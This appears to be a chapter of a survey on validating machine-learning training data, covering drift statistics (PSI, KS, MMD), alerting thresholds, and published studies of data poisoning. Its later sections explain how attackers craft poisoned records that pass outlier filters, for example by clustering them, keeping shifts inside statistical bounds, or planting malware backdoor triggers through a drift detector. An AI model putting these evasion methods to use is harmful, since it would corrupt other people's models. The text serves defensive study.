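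When a dataset failed its tests, Amazon's users could halt its publication before other teams trained on it. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* (2018), which presents the open-source version, also describes quarantining the failing data and notifying an engineer.

Google's engineers start from an automatically generated schema and Amazon's from tests they write themselves, but Amazon's system also suggests tests. Schelter and colleagues tried this on records of 5,180 Twitter users. The system proposed rules based on a random 10% of the records, and the researchers checked them on the other 90%. Most of the rules held. The proposed list of languages covered 99.1% of the remaining users but left out rarer languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. The system also proposed that no two users should have posted the same number of messages, which was true of only 64% of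 the values in the remaining data. A small model trained on column names from other databases estimated that this rule had a 2% chance of being right, so the system removed it. The model also gave a 1% chance to the rule that usernames are unique, which was correct. Schelter and colleagues preferred to lose a good rule occasionally because false alarms made users trust the system less.

Tests that compare a new batch with earlier data need some record of that data, but not always the data itself. The system tracks the share of missing values by storing two numbers, the count of all records so far and the count of complete ones, and adding each new batch's counts to them. On a product catalogue that grew to 120 million records, the time for such tests stayed constant, whereas recomputing everything took longer with each batch. Other statistics need more storage. Finding how many values occur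 only once requires a count for every value, which for a column of product numbers is practically a copy of the column.

This lets the payment company compare a new batch with figures from three years ago even if it has deleted the payment records. But it can compare only the statistics it recorded at the time. If it wants to know whether night-time purchases from new accounts were rare three years ago, and nobody counted them, it needs the original records.

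Schelter and colleagues came close to detecting hostile data in one demonstration. They imagined a team that trains a model on Reddit discussions and wants to avoid days with a lot of trolling. Reddit marks some posts as controversial, so they tracked the daily share of these posts on each discussion board and flagged any day when it was more than three standard deviations above the earlier mean. Several boards had sudden spikes. Many user accounts had also disappeared on those days, which suggested that trolls had been active. However, these trolls were not trying to hide from a data check.

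Companies did not always make good use of such tools. In a later review, *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues wrote that they knew of no widely adopted solution. They describe engineers who store numbers as text because text can never fail a type check. This makes sense when someone has to fix a broken pipeline in the middle of the night, but it disables the check for every later batch. Engineers also replace missing values with valid ones, so a test for missing values finds nothing.

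Biessmann and colleagues also make the more basic objection that a check of the data alone does not account for how the model uses them. Many models ignore most of their inputs, so a shift in an ignored input causes a false alarm. Conversely, replacing a few letters with digits can get an insult past a language filter while hardly changing any statistic of the batch.

### Four measures of shift

Testing whether two batches are similar is harder than testing whether an amount is positive, because a team has to choose a measure of the distance between the batches and a threshold.

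Google's engineers first considered standard measures from statistics and information theory. Product teams had trouble understanding what the values meant, so they did not know where to put the threshold. Google therefore settled on the largest difference in the share of any one value:

d = max over v of |q(v) − p(v)|,

where p(v) is the share of the reference data with the value v, and q(v) is its share of the new batch. Suppose 60% of the payment company's reference payments came through the web, 30% through the app and 10% by phone. In the new batch the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The largest difference is 0.10. Colyer gives a limit of 1% per value as an example of a setting, and this change is ten times as large. The alert also reports which value changed most, so an engineer knows where to look.

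Credit-scoring teams often use the population stability index (PSI) instead:

PSI = Σ (q(v) − p(v)) × ln(q(v) / p(v)).

Here the web contributes −0.10 × ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.018, the app contributes nothing, and the phone contributes 0.10 × ln 2 = 0.069. The total is about 0.088. Web and phone both changed by ten percentage points, but the phone's contribution is nearly four times as large because its share doubled.

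*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) uses the index and treats values below 0.1 as showing no significant difference. Many companies raise an alarm only at 0.2. The same change in payment channels is ten times over the limit on one common setting and within the limit on another. Neither threshold is based on harm, and the change does not matter at all if the fraud model doesn't use the payment channel.

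The index can also stay low when a small group grows fast. If night-time purchases from new accounts rise from 50 to 400 in a batch of 10,000 payments, their share grows eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%. The PSI for this group against all other payments is still only 0.074, again below 0.1.

For numbers, such as payment amounts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic avoids the need to sort values into categories. Let F(x) be the share of records with a value of x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

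D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 62% of the reference payments were for 50 euros or less, against 64% of the new ones, then D is at least 0.02. Random variation produces some gap even when nothing has changed. As *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the size of that gap does not depend on the shape of the reference distribution, so one formula gives the threshold for any continuous input. For n reference records and m new ones, a gap is significant at the 5% level if

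D > 1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m).

With 10,000 records on each side, the threshold is about 0.019, so a shift of two percentage points in small payments is significant. With 500 records on each side it is 0.086, and with a million it is 0.0019. On a very large batch, the test will therefore detect real changes that are far too small to affect a model.

Testing many inputs makes this worse. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so a company with 1,000 independent inputs will get about 50 false alarms every week. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each input is then tested at the 0.005% level, and the chance of any false alarm in a week is at most 5%.

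The correction makes the check less sensitive by raising the threshold for D from 0.019 to about 0.033. An attacker who supplies 200 of the 10,000 records can change any share by at most two percentage points, and so can add at most 0.02 to D. These records will almost never cause an alarm with the correction, whereas without it they might just cause one, alongside about 50 others that week.

All three measures are calculated for one input at a time, so they can miss changes in how inputs occur together. Suppose half of the reference payments are small and domestic and half are large and foreign, while in the new batch half are small and foreign and half are large and domestic. Half of the payments are still small and half are still domestic, so every test on a single input passes, even though none of the old combinations appear in the new batch.

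The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole records. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that gives a high value to similar records and a low one to different records. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the records and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the two.

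If both sets come from the same distribution, records are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. In the example, let 0 stand for small or domestic and 1 for large or foreign, and let σ be 1. The average similarity is 0.57 within each set and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. With a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 2026).

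To test whether a measured MMD is significant, the team mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and computes the MMD for each split. If the measured value is higher than 95% of the random ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. This takes a lot of computation, since with 10,000 records on each side there are 100 million pairs between the sets alone.

### How many shifts the tests detect

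In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They left the reference images alone and changed the new ones in ten ways. Some changes added weak, medium or strong noise, and others rotated, moved and enlarged the images. One removed some or all of the images of one class. Another made tiny alterations of the kind an attacker would use to fool a classifier. Two combined a change to the images with a change in the mix of classes. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and each test used between 10 and 10,000 new images.

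An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and testing each one separately requires a very strict correction for multiple testing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore tried several ways to summarise each image in a few numbers before testing. The best method was to run an ordinary image classifier on the old and new images and compare its outputs. The classifier gives one probability for each of ten classes, so only ten KS tests are needed. With 1,000 new images, this method detected 70% of the shifts, against 54% for KS tests on the raw pixels. MMD reached 61% with its best summary, and it required too much computation to run on more than 1,000 images.

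A payment company could do the same with almost no effort by comparing this week's fraud scores with last month's, because the model has already computed both.

The method missed many of the smaller shifts. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of changes that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected 10% of the images. Using 10,000 images raised the second figure only to 66%. Even with 10,000 images, it missed weak noise in 90% of cases. Most poisoning attacks are hard to detect this way because an attacker rarely controls as much as 10% of a batch. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers when so few records are affected.

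They also state that their method does not defend against a determined attacker. Summarising an image discards information, so many different images have the same summary. An attacker who knows how the summary works can change the images a great deal without changing their summaries.

To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. They obtained correct labels for the images it most confidently classified as new, then checked whether the original model still classified those images well. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. In one test, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The shift was obvious, but the original model still classified the new images well. Even the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits differed significantly,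 because people had written the sixes at a slightly different angle, but this shift was also harmless. The payment company could label a few dozen of its most unusual payments by phoning the customers, though a gang that owns the accounts would confirm that its purchases were legitimate.

In a later comparison under more realistic conditions, *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs. When nothing had changed, the PSI with a threshold of 0.2 raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two days with 200. It raised none with 300 or more. Chance explains this well, because if a team sorts a number into ten equally full bins and compares n new records with a large reference set, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n. That is 0.18 for 50 records, close to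 the threshold, but only 0.045 for 200.

KS tests gave false alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days out of 30 at every batch size. That rate looks too low for uncorrected tests, which should give a false alarm on about half of all days with 14 independent inputs at the 5% level. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the numbers in the tables are identical with and without it. The software probably applied a correction in both cases, so these figures are little evidence of how uncorrected tests perform.

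Singh then gradually raised people's recorded age by up to 20 years and left the other 13 inputs unchanged. With 200 records a day, KS tests detected the change on 90% of the affected days and the PSI on 84%, but MMD with its default settings never detected it. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), where all ten inputs shifted at once, KS and MMD both detected every case. MMD compares whole records, so normal variation in the other 13 inputs can hide a change in one.

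Work at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol shows the opposite weakness of single-input tests. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first repeated part of the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues and got similar detection rates. They then used artificial data in which the inputs stayed the same but their relation to the label changed. MMD detected every change in all five families of such data when it received inputs and labels together, while separate KS tests missed every change in two of them.

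The largest experiment used 137.5 million rows from the data behind Trendyol's recommendations. Pullu and colleagues gave each row an artificial label, changed the labeling rule partway through, and compared 50 successive portions with a fixed reference. In the strong version of the shift, about 26% of a portion's labels changed at the peak. A faster, approximate form of MMD detected 80.4% of the affected portions and gave false alarms on 3.2% of the others. The researchers set its threshold partly on the same data, so the false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher on other data.

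KS tests flagged every portion, affected or not. Some columns were essentially identification numbers, and the researchers had taken the first rows of each portion instead of a random sample, so these numbers always differed from the reference. A team can avoid this by excluding such columns and sampling at random.

In the weak version, at most about 1.4% of the labels in a portion changed, and no test could reliably distinguish affected portions from unaffected ones, even though each portion had 2.75 million rows. An attacker who controls 2% of the payment company's batch would make a change much closer to the weak version than to the strong one.

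### Testing the retrained model

If bad data gets past these checks, a team can still stop the resulting model before it makes decisions. Gmail has needed this second barrier against real attackers. Its spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to move the filter's boundary in their favour. Google saw at least four such large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

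The case shows that poisoning through user feedback was a routine problem at one of the world's largest email services ten years after Nelson and colleagues tried it on SpamBayes in the laboratory. Bursztein gives no figures for how much the attacks shifted the filter, so we can't judge from this case how well Google's defences worked.

Of the three safeguards Bursztein recommends, the one that applies before training is to ensure that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies a large part of the training data. A team can cap the number of examples per user or give each additional report from the same user less weight. If a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on, a spammer who sends 1,000 reports from one account has about as much influence as seven or eight users who send one report each. But a spammer who sends one report from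 each of 1,000 accounts still has the influence of 1,000 users. Such limits make an attack more expensive but do not rule it out. Bursztein notes that they have created busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses.

The other two safeguards test the new model. One is a trusted test set, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset. It contains known attacks and normal messages, and a new classifier must label them correctly before it goes into use. The test shows whether the new classifier mislabels messages that the previous one labeled correctly.

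Comparing the new model with the old one on real traffic covers many more cases. A team can replay past traffic through both models, or run a dark launch, in which both models score live traffic but only the old model's decisions take effect. Neither method needs correct labels, because the team only looks at where the models disagree.

Suppose the payment company replays 10,000 payments, and the new fraud model approves 90 that the old one would have blocked. If these are spread over many merchants, the model may have adapted to new habits. But if 70 of them involve the same electronics shop, someone should look at the training records for that shop.

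Like a trusted test set, replay misses a backdoor whose trigger does not occur in the data. It may also miss slow poisoning, which can change each week's model too little to stand out. If the company has kept a model from a year ago, it can compare the new model with that one as well. The two will disagree much more often for harmless reasons, though, so the results take more work to interpret.

A team can also release the new model to a small share of users and compare the results with everyone else's. This works well for failures that show quickly. If the new model blocks far too many honest customers, complaints will arrive within hours, and only a few customers will have been affected. But it is a poor way to detect missed fraud, because the sample contains few frauds and the fraud labels arrive months late. With 10,000 payments a week, a release to 5% of customers covers about 500, of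 which perhaps 15 are fraudulent. If the old model misses three frauds in a group that size and the new one misses six, the difference could easily be chance.

Teams at Microsoft combined several of these methods, according to Colyer's summary of a 2019 internal study in which 551 employees answered a survey. Because changes to the data, settings or model can all affect the result, teams ran limited trials of several changes together and judged each trial by more than one metric. For sensitive data, people also reviewed the results by hand. The teams tagged each model with the data it was trained on, and each dataset with its source and the version of the code that extracted it. With these tags, an engineer who finds a fault in one batch can look up every model trained on it.

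## Poisoned data designed to pass the checks (2017–2026)

Accidental corruption often leaves obvious traces in a batch, but an attacker can study the data check first and design records that pass it. From 2017 on, researchers measured how much damage such records can do. This depends partly on their number, because a few records can change the statistics of a large batch only slightly.

### How far a small share can move a batch

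Suppose an attacker supplies a share e of a batch. Let P(A) be the probability that a clean record has some property A, and R(A) the probability that one of the attacker's records has it. In the whole batch, the probability is

Q(A) = (1 − e) × P(A) + e × R(A),

so the attacker has changed it by

Q(A) − P(A) = e × (R(A) − P(A)).

P(A) and R(A) both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the change is at most e in either direction. This holds for any property, including combinations such as "a night-time purchase from a new account, labelled legitimate".

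If the attacker supplies 50 of the payment company's 10,000 weekly records, e is 0.005. The KS statistic is a gap between two shares, so the attacker can add at most 0.005 to it, while the threshold for an alarm is about 0.019. The 50 records can still cause an alarm if chance alone would have produced a gap just below the threshold. For a single input, this raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to at most 27%. If the company applies the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 inputs, the probability for each input rises from 0.005% to at most 0.1%.

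A gap of 0.005 becomes significant only with about 148,000 records on each side, and ordinary changes would then cause alarms too.

MMD, which compares whole records, has a similar limit. If the kernel takes values between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the true MMD² from zero to at most 2e², which is 0.00005 here.

Other checks can still detect 50 poisoned records. If all 50 use a payment channel that has never occurred before, a schema check flags the first one. A single record can move an average by any amount, and if each of the 50 is for a million euros, the average payment rises from 40 to about 5,040 euros. If the records are nearly identical, they form 1,225 pairs of near-duplicates, while a normal batch might have a handful. To avoid these checks, a careful attacker uses values that already occur in the data, keeps the amounts ordinary and varies the records.

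The limit applies to the batch as a whole and is a poor guide to the effect on the model. Suppose an electronics shop has 50 payments in a normal batch, ten of them fraudulent. Adding 50 payments labelled legitimate raises the shop's share of the batch only from 0.5% to 1%, but it cuts the shop's fraud rate from 20% to 10%, and a fraud model may then rate the shop's payments as less risky.

An attacker can also change how often features occur together while leaving the frequency of each one almost unchanged. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes such an attack on image-generating models. The poisoned models produced each feature about as often as clean models did, and a statistical test on single features found no significant difference.

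### A bound on the damage after outlier removal

Tests on a whole batch miss small groups of records, so a defender can examine records one at a time and remove the outliers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm an attacker can do with records that pass this filter. They looked for a bound that covers every possible attack on a given filter, because somebody may invent a more harmful attack than those already known.

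Their filter treats each record as a point and finds the centre of each class by averaging all records with the same label. It removes a record that is too far from the centre of its class, either in overall distance or along the line joining the two centres, which is the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

The bound uses the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits a record. With the loss in this paper, every misclassified record counts at least 1 and no record counts less than 0, so the average loss is never below the error rate. Let r be the number of poisoned records per clean record, and let θ be any fixed model. Then

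loss of the trained model on clean data ≤ average loss of θ on clean data + r × largest loss of θ on any record that the filter permits.

The argument has three steps:

1. The right-hand side is the most that θ can lose on the clean and poisoned records together, whatever the attacker sends.
2. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of θ.
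3. The poisoned records cannot contribute a negative loss, so the trained model's loss on the clean records alone is no higher either.

Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data, and the worst record that the filter permits has a loss of 1.5. With three poisoned records per 100 clean ones, the bound is 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075, so the trained model's error rate is at most 7.5%. If the filter permits a record with a loss of 10, the bound rises to 0.33, which is a very weak guarantee.

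The bound assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean records the model needs. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to test a filter during design. It gives no guarantee for a model in use.

They first gave the filter the true class centres, which the attacker could not influence. The filter then worked well on two image collections, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of photographs of dogs and fish. Even with 30 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, no attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4%. The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.

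Film reviews were much easier to attack. When the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The collection uses 89,527 different words, many of them unrelated to the reviewer's opinion. An attacker can combine them in a huge number of ways while staying close to the centre of a class. The centres of the two classes are also close together, so the filter blocks few harmful directions. Payment records with hundreds of loosely relevant inputs may resemble the reviews more than the digits.

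In practice a defender has to estimate the class centres, often from the same data the attacker has poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments this way. With up to 5% poison, the digits and photographs were still safe. With 30%, the error rate rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. The attacker had moved a class centre, which turned the line between the centres, so the filter accepted points it would have rejected before.

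A company with a clean snapshot can do better by computing the centres from old records, which the new batch cannot affect. However, these centres go out of date like any fixed reference, and even perfect centres are not enough for data like the film reviews.

### Hiding in clusters

A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried to get past five common filters at once. Each filter removes the 5% of records in each class that look most unusual, but they measure this differently:

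- the distance from the centre of the class;
- the distance from that centre along the line between the classes;
- the loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included;
- the part of a record that the main patterns in the data cannot explain, as in the PCA monitor of 2008;
- the distance to the fifth-nearest other record.

The attacker added at most three poisoned records per 100 clean ones. The defender did not know which records were poisoned or what the attack was. The table gives the error rates with the filter that worked best in each case.

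| Data | Clean training examples | Error before | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails, spam or legitimate | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 1% | almost unchanged |

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters, so removing outliers does stop an attacker who hasn't planned for it.

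The new attacks work partly because they put the poisoned records close together. An outlier is a record unlike the others in the data, and those include the other poisoned records. The last filter removes a single strange message because it has no close neighbours. But three per cent of the Enron collection is about 124 messages, enough for an attacker to send dozens of similar ones. Each then has at least five close neighbours, so the filter treats it as normal even though the whole group is far from any real e-mail.

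Clustering also weakens two of the other filters. A model that adjusts to one message in the cluster fits all of them, which lowers its total loss much more than adjusting to a lone outlier would. The trained model therefore tends to fit the cluster, and the loss-based filter does not flag it. A cluster is also more likely to become one of the main patterns in the data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods from robust statistics that are guaranteed to flag any single record with a large effect on the model, but no single record in a cluster needs to have one.

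The two filters based on class centres are harder to fool this way, because poisoning 3% of the data barely moves a centre. To get past them, the attacker calculates which points do the most damage while staying within the permitted distance of the centres. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the linear models in the paper, an attacker can place all the poison at two points, one in each class, without weakening the attack.

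Deleting exact duplicates does not help much, since the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy. A defender could look for dense new groups that have no counterpart in older data, but legitimate events such as a midnight sale create them too.

Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender used a different loss function or trained less thoroughly than the attacker expected, the filter based on loss prevented much of the damage, but the other four filters did not. A company therefore gains some protection by keeping the details of its training private, but it can't be sure how much an attacker has worked out.

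The poisoned e-mails were also only lists of word counts, so the words did not have to form sentences. If someone reads 100 training messages chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is poisoned. The reader might not recognise it, because ordinary spam is often gibberish too.

A trusted test set would immediately expose a rise in the error rate from 3% to 24%, and the company would have to keep its old model until it found the poison. But two of the three attack methods in the paper can also target a few chosen examples, and a general test set would probably miss these targeted attacks. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, also recommend auditing the trained model, after their attack survived 11 defences that work on the data alone.

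### Stealthy poison in regression

These attacks were on classifiers, which choose between labels. A regression model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, and an attacker can falsify that number by a small amount instead of swapping one label for another. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied attackers who weigh damage against the risk of discovery:

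attacker's score = α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection.

When α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. Lowering α to 0.1 makes staying hidden the main goal, so the poisoned records lie close to the clean ones and each does less harm.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked models of loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Their attacker knew the training data and the type of model but not which defence was in use. They poisoned up to 45% of the training data, far more than one gang could supply to the payment company, but they had industrial sensors in mind. Many plants buy their sensors from the same few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one flaw can take over many of them cheaply.

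They first tested three existing defences. TRIM trains a model, keeps the records that the model fits best, retrains on those and repeats. Huber regression gives large errors less weight than ordinary regression does. SEVER removes records that have an unusually strong influence on the model. When the attacker prioritised stealth, models trained with most of these defences predicted worse than models trained with no defence.

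TRIM, for example, assumes that poisoned records have larger errors than clean ones. If the attacker keeps the false values moderate and supplies enough of them, the model shifts towards the poison. The clean records then have the larger errors, and TRIM throws them away.

Part of the harm may come from the set-up. The researchers had to choose in advance what share of records the defences would reject, and they used 40% throughout. When little of the data is poisoned, rejecting that much means discarding many clean records. However, in a simpler artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned records and still began to fail when they exceeded about 24% of the data.

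Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found the same weakness in models that predict the results of a robot's actions. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, they altered records while keeping them near the model's normal prediction error, and the records passed several checks not adapted to the attack.

The new defence from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, BayesClean, needs no estimate of how much poison there is. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a standard deviation σ along with each prediction:

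σ² = noise in the data + uncertainty about the model.

BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations (σ) of the predicted value, sends those between 0.5 and 1.5 to a person for inspection, and rejects those further away. It uses the same limits on every dataset. Poison that disagrees with the clean data increases the estimated noise, which raises σ and widens the range of acceptable values. This makes BayesClean less likely than TRIM to reject clean records when the model has already shifted.

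BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. With less poison, it was only competitive. Its limits are also strict, since about 62% of clean records would lie more than half a standard deviation from the prediction if errors followed a normal distribution. The experiments had no human inspector and rejected the doubtful records, which might not be practical for a company short of data.

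BayesClean's user knew nothing about the attack and had no trusted data. DUTI, another defence in the comparison, had a small set of trusted records and also performed well on three of the four datasets. It did badly on house prices, where it had only eight trusted records, compared with 48 to 296 on the others. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but the results suggest that even a modest amount of protected data helps if there is enough to represent the problem.

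The researchers split each dataset at random, so the clean data did not change over time. If house prices really rose by 20%, correct new records would also lie far from the old predictions. A defence that rejects such records could keep the model from learning about the rise.

### When a drift detector selects the training data

The defences described so far keep unusual records out of the training data. Malware detection teams sometimes do the opposite and add the most unusual programs, because an outdated model has the most to learn from them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examined whether an attacker can exploit this.

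In their set-up, a classifier labels each new program as harmful or harmless, and a drift detector measures how much the program differs from the training data. Human analysts examine the most unusual programs, usually the top 500 (out of 6,212 in the collection of Windows programs). The analysts block any malware they find, and the programs they examined go into the next training set.

The attacker plants a backdoor without any false labels. The trigger is a set of additions that don't change what a program does, such as unused space at the end of the file. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform where the defender collects samples. Analysts correctly label these programs harmless, and the retrained classifier may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless program. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware to get it past the classifier.

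The defender knew the true label of every program in the training data but had no time to look for subtle additions. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and nothing about the internals of the defender's models. To succeed, a piece of malware had to get past the classifier and avoid ranking among the 500 most unusual programs.

The classifier alone gave little protection, even without poisoning. On Windows programs, 96% to 100% of malware with the trigger got past a classifier trained on clean data. With 100 poisoned programs in the training data, the figure was between 87% and 100%, depending on the model that the attacker had used to design the trigger, so the poison contributed nothing. Poisoning made more difference on Android programs when the attacker could change only 50 features. There, 4,000 poisoned programs raised the attack's success rate from about 72% to between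 87% and 88%.

The drift detector made the attack less predictable. Yang and colleagues tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder to compress each program into a short list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from the centre of each class. Transcendent measures how well a program fits its predicted class compared with the training examples, and can use either an autoencoder or the classifier itself. When the detector used an autoencoder, adding more poison sometimes made the whole attack less successful.

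An autoencoder has to rebuild each program from a compressed code, so different programs need different codes. Room near the centre of the harmless class is limited, so the autoencoder has to spread poisoned programs out as their number grows. Programs with the trigger end up further from the centre, so malware with the trigger looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000.

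A defender can't rely on this effect, because the distance did not grow with a larger autoencoder on the same Windows programs, and the attacker can also send fewer poisoned programs. But every program the defender added in these experiments came from the attacker. A real selection would include many genuine new programs, so real attacks of this kind would probably be harder.

The drift detector gives an attacker a second obstacle. But it also selects which programs the analysts see and add to the training data, so an attacker can get poisoned programs in by making them look unusual. To catch these, the analysts would have to examine how a program was built as well as whether it does harm.

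### Drift alarms and flipped labels

A drift alarm might show when an attack is under way. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, compared drift alarms with poisoning in classifiers that learn from each record as it arrives. They used network traffic from internet-connected household devices and mislabelled a chosen share of the training records. In other runs they left the labels unchanged and altered each input by up to 10% of its range.

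Their most sensitive detector, EDDM, measures how far apart a model's mistakes are and raises an alarm when they come closer together. Its only input is whether each prediction matched the recorded label, so it can't take into account where a record came from. The table gives each classifier's accuracy and number of alarms in the runs with flipped labels and no added defence.

| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
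|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94%, 13 alarms | 94%, 13 alarms | 6%, 10 alarms |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94%, 13 alarms | 94%, 13 alarms | 6%, 10 alarms |
| Adaptive random forest | 94%, 13 alarms | 84%, 3 alarms | 6%, 10 alarms |
| Leveraging bagging | 90%, no alarms | 19%, 15 alarms | 6%, 10 alarms |
| Streaming random patches | 94%, 2 alarms | 29%, 5 alarms | 6%, 7 alarms |

With three of the five classifiers, the detector raised more alarms on clean data than when every label was wrong. With the other two, alarms increased with poisoning, but for streaming random patches the increase could easily be chance, since a second run of that classifier on clean data produced 13 alarms instead of 2.

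Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether the alarms occurred at poisoned records. None did in the runs with flipped labels. With altered inputs, one classifier produced 24 alarms, one of which occurred at a poisoned record. This comparison is hard to interpret because when every training label is wrong, any alarm during training must occur at a poisoned record. A count of zero therefore makes sense only if the alarms came from a separate stream of test records. In that case, there is no reason to expect the positions to match, so the number of alarms is better evidence than their timing.

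The experiment was also limited to a single dataset and included no tests of statistical significance. A model could reach the reported 94% accuracy by giving every record the more common label, and the other reported scores are consistent with classifiers doing this. Some of the classifiers may therefore have learned almost nothing, in which case the 13 alarms probably just show where the rarer kind of traffic came in bursts.

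The study's own defence also shows why a team should test a defence on clean data. It adds training records made with the attacker's method, so the defender has to know what kind of attack to expect. It raised the accuracy of streaming random patches from 6% to 91% when all labels were flipped, but lowered it from 94% to 11% when none were. The data seems to have only two labels, so flipping a label the attacker has already flipped restores the correct one, whereas flipping a correct label poisons the data.

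Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning. With the Hoeffding tree, there were 13 alarms when no data had been poisoned. A fall in the number of alarms doesn't show that the data is clean either, since the tree had the fewest alarms when every label was wrong.

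## Comparing new data with many past days to reduce false alarms (2021–2023)

Engineers stop reading alarms that are usually wrong. This happened at the company where Shankar and colleagues built their data check. An earlier version of their paper, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), names the company as Meta and describes an alert its engineers had tried before. The alert notified the engineer on call if any input's completeness, the share of records that have a value for that input, fell by more than 30%.

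On almost any day, some of the tens of thousands of inputs were broken, so engineers got constant notifications and silenced them. Some got better alerts by tuning the threshold by hand, but the best threshold varied widely between datasets and took months to find, and the engineers eventually abandoned the tool.

The values really had gone missing in these cases, but losing an unimportant input rarely harms a model, and the engineers needed to know which faults would do harm.

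### False alarms and stale models

A fault that goes undetected can do harm twice. In the example of the app release without sound, the model in use first receives wrong audio inputs. Its predictions suffer again after engineers fix the sound, because the company has already retrained it on the wrong values. At Meta, finding and fixing such a bug often took longer than the time between retrainings.

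Blocking a retraining also has a cost, because the old model goes stale. Let S be the cost of skipping a good batch, and D the extra cost of training on a bad one instead of keeping the old model. If p is the probability that the batch is bad, blocking is cheaper on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + D).

Suppose skipping a good batch costs the payment company 2,500 euros in additional wrong decisions, and training on a bad one costs 20,000 euros. The company should block any batch that has more than an 11% chance of being bad, even though most of the batches it blocks will be harmless. This calculation leaves out the time engineers spend investigating each alarm, which is what made people at Meta give up.

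Shankar and colleagues call a day's batch corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse in the next period than a recent baseline, for example if accuracy is 5% below its average over the last seven days. A batch with hundreds of broken inputs can therefore count as fine if the retrained model still performs well. The definition is hard to apply once a check is running, because blocked batches aren't used for training, so nobody finds out whether the alarms were right.

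They judge a check by two numbers:

precision = corrupted batches with an alarm / all batches with an alarm

recall = corrupted batches with an alarm / all corrupted batches

Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Shankar and colleagues set the threshold so that the check catches 90% of the corrupted batches, then measure its precision. Suppose 10 of 100 batches are corrupted and a check catches nine of them. If it also raises 27 false alarms, its precision is 25%, and engineers investigate four alarms for every real fault they find.

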